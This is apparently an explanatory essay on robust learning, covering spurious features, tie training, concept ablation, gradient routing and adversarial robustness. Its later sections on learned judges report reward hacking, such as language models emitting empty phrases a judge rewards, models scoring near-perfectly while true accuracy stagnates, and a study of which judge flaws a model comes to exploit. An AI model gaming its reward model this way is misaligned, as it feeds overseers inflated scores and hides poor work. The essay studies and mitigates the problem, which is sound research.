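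Labelling the groups of a whole training set takes a lot of work. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) calculates the weight of each training example using group labels for the validation set only, and reports the best worst-group accuracy so far on standard benchmarks. It also warns that wrong class labels concentrated in the small groups can substantially reduce worst-group accuracy, even when the dataset as a whole has only moderate noise. In the example, two wrong labels among the five untagged pneumonia cases would be 2% of the dataset but 40% of a group that counts for a quarter of the loss.

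Retraining only the last layer is a quicker way to use a balanced dataset. The developer trains a network normally, freezes everything except the final linear classifier, and refits it on data in which the tag no longer predicts the label. This works if the network has already learned useful features of the lungs but gives them too little weight. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes later versions that need few or no group labels.

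*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) finds that linear probes, which are linear classifiers fitted to a network's activations, rely less on spurious features after whitening. Whitening transforms the activations so that they are uncorrelated and all vary equally. A likely reason for the improvement is that training tends towards small weights, which favours features that vary strongly, and whitening removes that advantage.

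Contrastive methods change the features themselves by training the network to produce similar activations for images of the same class with different spurious attributes, such as pneumonia with and without a tag. This reduces the tag's effect on the activations. *SpurCon* (2026) applies this idea to medical images and reduces the labelling it requires. Experts choose a few examples with each spurious attribute, and the method averages the activations for each group. It then assigns each remaining image the attribute whose average its activations most resemble, without training an extra model to learn the attributes. This requires the activations to reflect the attribute, and they might not reflect a faint artefact.

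### Pairs of equally good answers

Language models also learn unwanted features. Developers often train them on pairs of answers in which a person preferred one. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* lists length, an agreeable tone and flattery among the features that such training can reward instead of quality.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, study spurious features in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to score the preferred answer above the other. They prove, for a simplified linear model, that DPO gives weight to a spurious feature either because preferred answers have more of it on average or because differences in the feature correlate with differences in quality. Both are properties of the data distribution, so more data of the same kind doesn't help.

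Their remedy, tie training, adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in irrelevant ways, and labels each answer as the winner half the time. If m is the model's score for the first answer minus its score for the second, the average loss on such a pair is

−½·[ln σ(m) + ln σ(−m)], where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)).

Suppose the model scores a long answer 2 points above an equally good short one. The loss is 0.13 when the long answer is labelled better and 2.13 when the short one is, or 1.13 on average. Equal scores would give an average of 0.69, the lowest possible. Quality can't explain the difference in scores because the answers are equally good, so training can reduce the loss only by giving length less weight. Once that weight reaches zero, the ties have no further effect.

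In one experiment, a small Llama model chose between two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined the right choice, but in training, irrelevant details such as the street number and the age of the building almost always pointed to the same hotel. When the researchers reversed that correlation, the model was right 64% of the time after ordinary DPO and 87% after DPO with added ties. Accuracy under the original correlation stayed at 92%. Ties that differed little in the irrelevant details gave only 77%, so more data alone doesn't explain the improvement.

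In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) work out which ties help most. They choose the pairs whose scores differ most, because a pair that the model already scores equally teaches it nothing. Choosing them requires only the model's outputs. In a similar hotel task with the correlation reversed, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In a second task, where the safer answer was always the right choice but usually contained more emojis during training, accuracy was 68.4% with the chosen ties and 59.3% with random ones.

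Both tasks let the researchers construct exact ties, which is much harder with real answers. A judge who overrates length may rate a long, weak answer equal to a short, good one. Training on that pair would teach the model to accept length in place of quality, which is the fault tie training is supposed to correct.

### Blocking a direction inside the network

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) requires the developer to find the unwanted concept in the model's activations. If the unit vector v points in the concept's direction, the method replaces the activations h during fine-tuning with

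h − (h·v)·v,

which removes the part of h along v. The model can't reduce its loss by using that direction, so it should learn the task in some other way.

Superposition makes removing a direction less precise than it looks. In the invented layer with two activations, "dog" lies along (1, 0), "cat" along (0, 1) and "truck" along (0.71, −0.71). If an image has one unit of dog evidence, removing the truck direction changes its activations from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), which match dog and cat equally.

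Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, compared CAFT with other methods in nine setups where the training data showed a wanted and an unwanted trait together. In one, the model trained on French answers that gave dangerous advice about extreme sports. It was supposed to learn to speak French without becoming harmful on unrelated questions. On average, CAFT's trade-off between suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one was worse than that of the best methods.

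The researchers' own method takes nearly the opposite approach. They first train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, to produce the unwanted trait. They attach the adapter during the main training, so that training pushes the rest of the model less towards the trait, and then remove it. The method's three versions had the best average trade-offs, but the confidence intervals were wide and results varied a lot between setups. The tests are also not ideal evidence against CAFT, because the researchers who ran them invented a competing method.

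### Choosing where the network learns something

Gradient routing controls where in a network learning takes place. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) label some training examples as unwanted and block their gradients everywhere except in a chosen part of the network. After training, they delete that part.

This method has an advantage over filtering out the labelled examples when many of the unwanted examples have no label. Once the chosen part of the network has learned to handle the labelled ones, it also responds to the unlabelled ones, so the rest of the network has less to learn from them. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. With incomplete labels, their method removed knowledge of stories about forests from a small language model more thoroughly than filtering did, though the model became worse at other stories.

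They also tested routing on an agent moving around a grid with two targets, one of them unwanted. The reward differed between the targets only in some episodes, and the agent could see which episodes these were. Ordinary training taught it to avoid the unwanted target in those episodes and head for it in the others. With routing, the researchers could switch off the part of the network that had learned to approach the unwanted target. With 5% of targets under oversight, the routed agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much oversight.

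In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) applied an improved version of routing to a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted topic. At any given level of performance on other topics, the model knew less biology than models trained on filtered data. Training took about 6% more computation to reach the same general performance. To regain its original level in biology, the model needed further training on 92 million words and word fragments of biology text, the same amount as after strict filtering. After a method that removes knowledge from a finished model, 13 million were enough.

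*Memorization Sinks* (2025) reported less encouraging results. It used a similar method to confine memorised text to certain neurons, but the model performed worse than a standard one even with those neurons in place. Removing them did more damage the longer the model had trained. Shilov and colleagues' newer version blocks gradients in a way that disturbs the rest of the network less, which may explain its more encouraging results. However, their models were small.

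These experiments mostly separate topics or behaviours that occur in different examples. A hospital tag and a lung occur in the same X-ray, so sending the whole example to one part of the network wouldn't separate them. Gradient routing could in principle treat regions of an image differently, but the developer would again need masks.

### What the developer has to know

The methods differ most in the information they require. The table shows what each would need in order to deal with the hospital tag.

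| Information | Methods | For the hospital tag | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A norm and budget | Adversarial training | Nothing about the tag | Leaves the tag in use |
| A mask | Gradient penalties, perturbing marked pixels | An outline of the tag on some X-rays | Masks that cover relevant pixels |
| A group label | Group DRO, last-layer retraining, contrastive methods | Whether each of a set of X-rays has a tag | Rare groups, wrong labels within them |
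| A pair | Tie training, for language models | The image equivalent would be each X-ray with and without its tag | Pairs that differ in something relevant |
| An internal direction | Concept ablation | The direction that represents "tag" | Overlap with useful features |
| Labels for unwanted examples | Gradient routing | Examples in which only the tag matters | Unwanted and wanted features in the same example |

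A mask or a group label is the obvious choice for the tag, because a hospital can collect either without knowing anything about the network. Unlike adversarial training, most of these methods require someone to notice the unwanted feature first. Tie training is a partial exception, because two equally good answers can differ in many ways at once, and training on them reduces the weight of every irrelevant difference, including those nobody has listed.

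Noticing one unwanted feature may not be enough, either. Ghitu and colleagues point out that when a network with several shortcuts loses one, it can rely more heavily on the others. A network that has learned to ignore the hospital tag might use the patient's position or the make of the scanner instead, and a test that only removes the tag would not detect this.

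## When should non-robust features be discouraged?

A hospital tag is clearly an unwanted feature because it doesn't show anything about the lungs. It is less clear whether a network should use a non-robust feature such as the dog photograph's texture. The answer depends on who or what might change the images, and on how much accuracy the network loses without the feature.

### Security

An attacker who can alter a network's input can use non-robust features to change its answer without anyone noticing. A developer who expects such attacks therefore has a reason to train against them and accept some loss of clean accuracy.

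But attackers don't have to keep their changes small. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes stickers that made a network read a stop sign as a yield sign, and printed glasses that made a network identify a man as the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time. The stickers and glasses are easy to see, and they change pixels by far more than 8/255.

The security argument is therefore strongest where an attacker has to avoid notice, for example because a moderator also looks at the images. Even there, the protection is partial. The leading robust CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about 26% of attacked images, so an attacker who tries five different images has about a 78% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent.

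### Explanations

Ilyas and colleagues argue that a network's explanations can't be both faithful and meaningful to people while the network relies on non-robust features. A faithful explanation must include the features the network used. If people can't understand some of those features, they can't fully understand the explanation, and leaving the features out makes it misleading. Smoothing or tidying the explanation afterwards only hides these features, so the developer has to change the training.

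*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* illustrates the point with a CT slice of a kidney. After an attack, a robust network's map of the most influential pixels stayed centred on the relevant anatomy, while a standard network's map changed markedly and looked almost like noise.

The assumption that people can't understand non-robust features is weak, because some of these features seem to respond to whiskers or noses, which people do understand. A physician may also prefer a more accurate network to a more understandable one. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* leaves this question open and suggests asking clinicians which they would choose for different uses. The interpretability argument matters most when someone has to check the reasons for individual decisions, as a radiologist does before overruling a network.

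### Optimising against a learned judge

Developers often can't write down exactly what they want from an AI system, so they train a second model, called a judge or reward model, to score outputs as people would. They then train the system to get high scores. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* warns that a judge can be right on almost every ordinary input and still be unsafe for this purpose, because a large search for high scores may find unusual inputs on which the judge is wrong.

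The invented dog classifier shows how a non-robust feature could cause this. Suppose a generator tries to raise the classifier's score by changing each pixel of the dog photograph by up to 8/255. It does best by changing only the texture. This raises the score from 2.0 to about 5.1, but the picture still shows the same dog.

High test accuracy doesn't rule out such failures. The essay describes an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues, who trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, in a high-dimensional space. The network made no errors on 10 million random points. But its boundary was in the wrong place along most axes, so a deliberate search could still find points it misclassified.

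Researchers disagree about whether better training can remove these errors. In a 2018 exchange quoted in the essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" that no realistic amount of computing power would remove. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, guessed that adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data. The essay leans towards Christiano's view, partly because attacks on Gaziv and colleagues' robust networks also changed what people saw. Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling estimates suggest that larger networks and more data help, but with rapidly diminishing returns.

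One commenter on the essay objects that adversarial training needs a list of allowed changes and the correct label for each changed input. For photographs, researchers usually assume that a small change doesn't change the label. There is no obvious equivalent for the plans of a very capable AI system, since a small change can turn a good plan into a bad one. People could label the changed plans themselves, but that would be slow, and people can be fooled too.

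### Do systems find a judge's weaknesses?

Image generators provide the most direct evidence. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, which makes pictures from text, against a learned model of human preference. They measured how far a small change to a picture x could lower the judge's score r:

sharpness = E[r(x) − min over allowed δ of r(x+δ)].

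During training, sharpness was negatively correlated with scores from two other preference models (−0.80 and −0.67). Many things change during training, so these correlations don't show that sharpness caused the lower scores. Kim and Sim also tried to intervene by training the generator on the judge's approximate worst score near each picture and making small worst-case changes to the generator's weights. The table shows the largest improvement they found with this generator.

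| Generator | HPS v2.1, the training judge's family | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| Fine-tuning with worst-case changes | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the first score slightly and lowered PickScore, as one would expect if the generator exploited the judge. But the intervention raised the first score much more, so part of the benefit may come from better optimisation in general. All three scores also come from learned models. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that widely used image judges share a weakness in detecting structural artefacts, so agreement between them doesn't guarantee that people would agree. Kim and Sim also ran a human evaluation, but it had only 17 participants.

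Language models exploit their judges too. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run in which a model came to produce short, empty phrases that its judge kept rewarding. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports that models got near-perfect scores from judges of step-by-step reasoning while the models' true accuracy stagnated.

Adversarial training of the judge helps. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained judges on several kinds of altered text, including misspellings and irrelevant sentences. The table shows how often an attack with up to 512 rounds of edits made a worse answer outscore a better one.

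| Judge | Misspellings and simple word edits | Word swaps chosen by gradient | Plausible word substitutions | Accuracy on unaltered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 63.3% |
| Adversarially trained | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 62.9% |

The judge lost almost no accuracy, but it gained little protection against plausible substitutions, which its training didn't include. The researchers then trained a language model against each judge and used another model to compare the results. The model trained against the more robust judge was rated better in 46.1% of comparisons and the other in 39.9%, with ties in the rest. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports more stable training and better performance, using about three times the usual compute.

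It would be too strong to say that optimisation finds whatever weaknesses a judge has. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with a judge as the only source of reward. For each known flaw in the judge, they calculated

expected rewards per step = number of answers × share that use the flaw × share of those that the judge accepts.

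With 256 answers per step, a flaw that appears in 2% of answers and that the judge wrongly accepts 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. The model came to exploit a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first flaw it exploited was always the one expected to earn the most rewards, but it was the flaw the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs. All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, where few other answers earn a reward, so a wrongly accepted answer has more influence on training.

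Lyu and colleagues had to teach the model to produce the faulty answers first. Without that, it exploited no flaws in 300 training steps. A more capable model, or the same model trained for longer, might find more, and in some runs the model later switched to a flaw that the judge accepted more often. An image generator trained through its judge's gradient doesn't need to find a flaw by chance, because the gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel.

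These results support making judges robust, but small perturbations are only part of the problem. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) concludes from earlier research that systems mostly exploit readable features of language that correlate with high scores. Length, for example, is a spurious feature, but no tiny edit turns a long answer into a short one, so a developer also needs methods such as tie training.

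### Lost accuracy and lost knowledge

The most practical argument against discouraging non-robust features is that they help on ordinary inputs. Discouraging them causes errors now, while the attack or change in the data may never come. More data can reduce this loss of accuracy, which was very small for the text judges, but a developer has to choose among the networks available today.

Buckner adds that a feature people can't perceive may still be real knowledge about the world. The argument starts from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's question of why green emeralds support the claim that all emeralds are green more than the claim that all emeralds are "grue", meaning green before some future date and blue after it. Another philosopher, W. V. Quine, answered that evolution gave people a sense of similarity that had helped their ancestors survive. But that sense may be a poor guide to protein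 folding.

In its first protein-folding competition, the AI system AlphaFold beat the leading analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Buckner speculates that such systems succeed by using complex patterns, spread across the whole protein, that people can't grasp. Similarly, many birds have an extra type of colour receptor, so plumage that looks dull to people may look striking to them because of real colour differences that people can't see.

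These examples support using features that people can't understand, but such features aren't necessarily non-robust. A pattern across a protein could be incomprehensible and still survive every small change in the measurements. The argument does show that people's inability to see a feature is a poor reason to discard it.

Buckner also warns that a predictive pattern may be an artefact of the method of observation. A lens flare, for example, indicates where a bright light is, but its appearance depends partly on the lens. Buckner suggests checking whether very different methods find the same feature, and whether intervening on it has the expected effects.

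Non-robust features do only moderately well on the first check. Different architectures trained on labels learn similar ones, but Li and colleagues found that these features were much less useful to networks trained in other ways. A developer could run the second check by photographing the same dog with a different camera. A texture that appears in both photographs is probably fur, while one that disappears is an artefact of the old camera. Even an artefact can be useful while the camera stays the same, so Buckner says it depends whether science should rely on such features.

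### The choice of norm

Another objection is that "non-robust" depends on a norm and budget that people chose. Nothing about dogs determines which budget to use when judging the dog photograph's texture. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, describing features as non-robust "under a human-selected notion of similarity". They describe robust training as imposing a prior, a preference for certain features that the developer sets before seeing the data. In their Gaussian model, for a given total variance, an attack does the least extra damage when the data vary equally in every direction. Vulnerability in this model comes from a mismatch between how the data vary and how the norm measures distance.

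This is a good argument against copying 8/255 from a benchmark, but not against every norm. If a scanner's readings drift by up to two brightness steps, a budget of 2/255 matches that drift. Standard training also has built-in biases, such as a tendency towards small weights, so avoiding a norm doesn't avoid the choice of which bias to impose. The exact budget may also matter less than it seems. When the medical study raised its budget from 4/255 to 8/255, robust networks became slightly less accurate on clean images, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

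### How many images must be corrupted?

The medical study concludes that the decision depends on where the network will be used. Its results make it possible to say how common corrupted images must be before robust training pays off. Let a be the accuracy that robust training loses on ordinary images, b the accuracy it gains on corrupted ones, and q the share of images that are corrupted. Robust training improves overall accuracy if b·q is greater than a·(1 − q), or

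q > a/(a + b).

For PathMNIST, a is 12.47 points and b is 20.89, so the break-even share is about 37%. For OctMNIST, a is 10.30 and b is 33.18, so the share is about 24%. PneumoniaMNIST may have no break-even share, because robust training lowered accuracy on ordinary X-rays and didn't give the best results on corrupted ones.

The calculation assumes that the clinic's corrupted images resemble the study's artificial ones, that every class matters equally and that all errors are equally serious. If an error on a corrupted image is k times as serious as one on an ordinary image, the threshold becomes a/(a + k·b). The table shows how much the threshold changes.

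| Situation | PathMNIST | OctMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted images, equal costs | 37% | 24% |
| Errors on corrupted images cost three times as much | 17% | 9% |
| Errors on corrupted images cost a third as much | 64% | 48% |
| Ordinary data augmentation already provides half the gain | 54% | 38% |
| Attacks of 4/255 instead of corruption, equal costs | 18% | 15% |

Errors on corrupted images might do less harm if staff notice a blurred scan and repeat it. The augmentation row is hypothetical and assumes no loss of accuracy on ordinary images, but it shows where the estimate is most doubtful. The study didn't train any network on corrupted images.

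The kind of error also matters. Suppose robust training loses 10 points of accuracy on ordinary images and gains 20 on corrupted ones. It then reduces total errors only if more than 33% of images are corrupted. If all the lost points are missed diseases, all the gained points are avoided false alarms, and a missed disease is five times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold rises to 50/(50 + 20), or 71%.

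A fixed share of affected images is a less natural assumption for attacks, because attackers choose when to act and will pick the cases where an error benefits them most. If an error on an attacked tissue slide did 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, robust training would be worthwhile even if only about one image in 460 were attacked.

### Keeping the features but limiting the risk

A laboratory with a fixed camera and no likely attackers can reasonably keep non-robust features. A clinic could use a standard network for ordinary scans and a robust one for corrupted scans. At PathMNIST's break-even share, either network alone would be about 65% accurate, while perfect switching would give about 73%. Real switching would be less accurate because the clinic would make mistakes in detecting corruption. Switching also wouldn't stop an attacker whose changes are too small to detect.

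A developer could also run both networks and ask a person to review the images on which they disagree. This could take a lot of work, since the two networks compared in *Natural Jammers* disagree on at least one ordinary photograph in seven, even without attacks. Mixed classifiers avoid the reviews but still use the standard network's fragile features.

Researchers have tried monitoring or editing specific weaknesses in learned judges. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to detect and reduce a judge's reliance on shortcuts. *HARVE* (2026) compares good answers with versions designed to exploit the judge, finds the directions in the judge's activations that separate them, and removes those directions from the final scoring step. This method requires no retraining and preserved the judges' general ability, but the developer first needs examples of the weakness.

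*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find a judge's weaknesses during training. A language model periodically reads the system's outputs and writes penalties for bad behaviour that the judge seems to reward. In clinical counselling and creative writing, this made longer training possible and improved results on outside tests. The penalties still helped after the researchers retrained the judge on the behaviours they had found, which suggests that fixing a judge's known weaknesses leaves others for the system to exploit.
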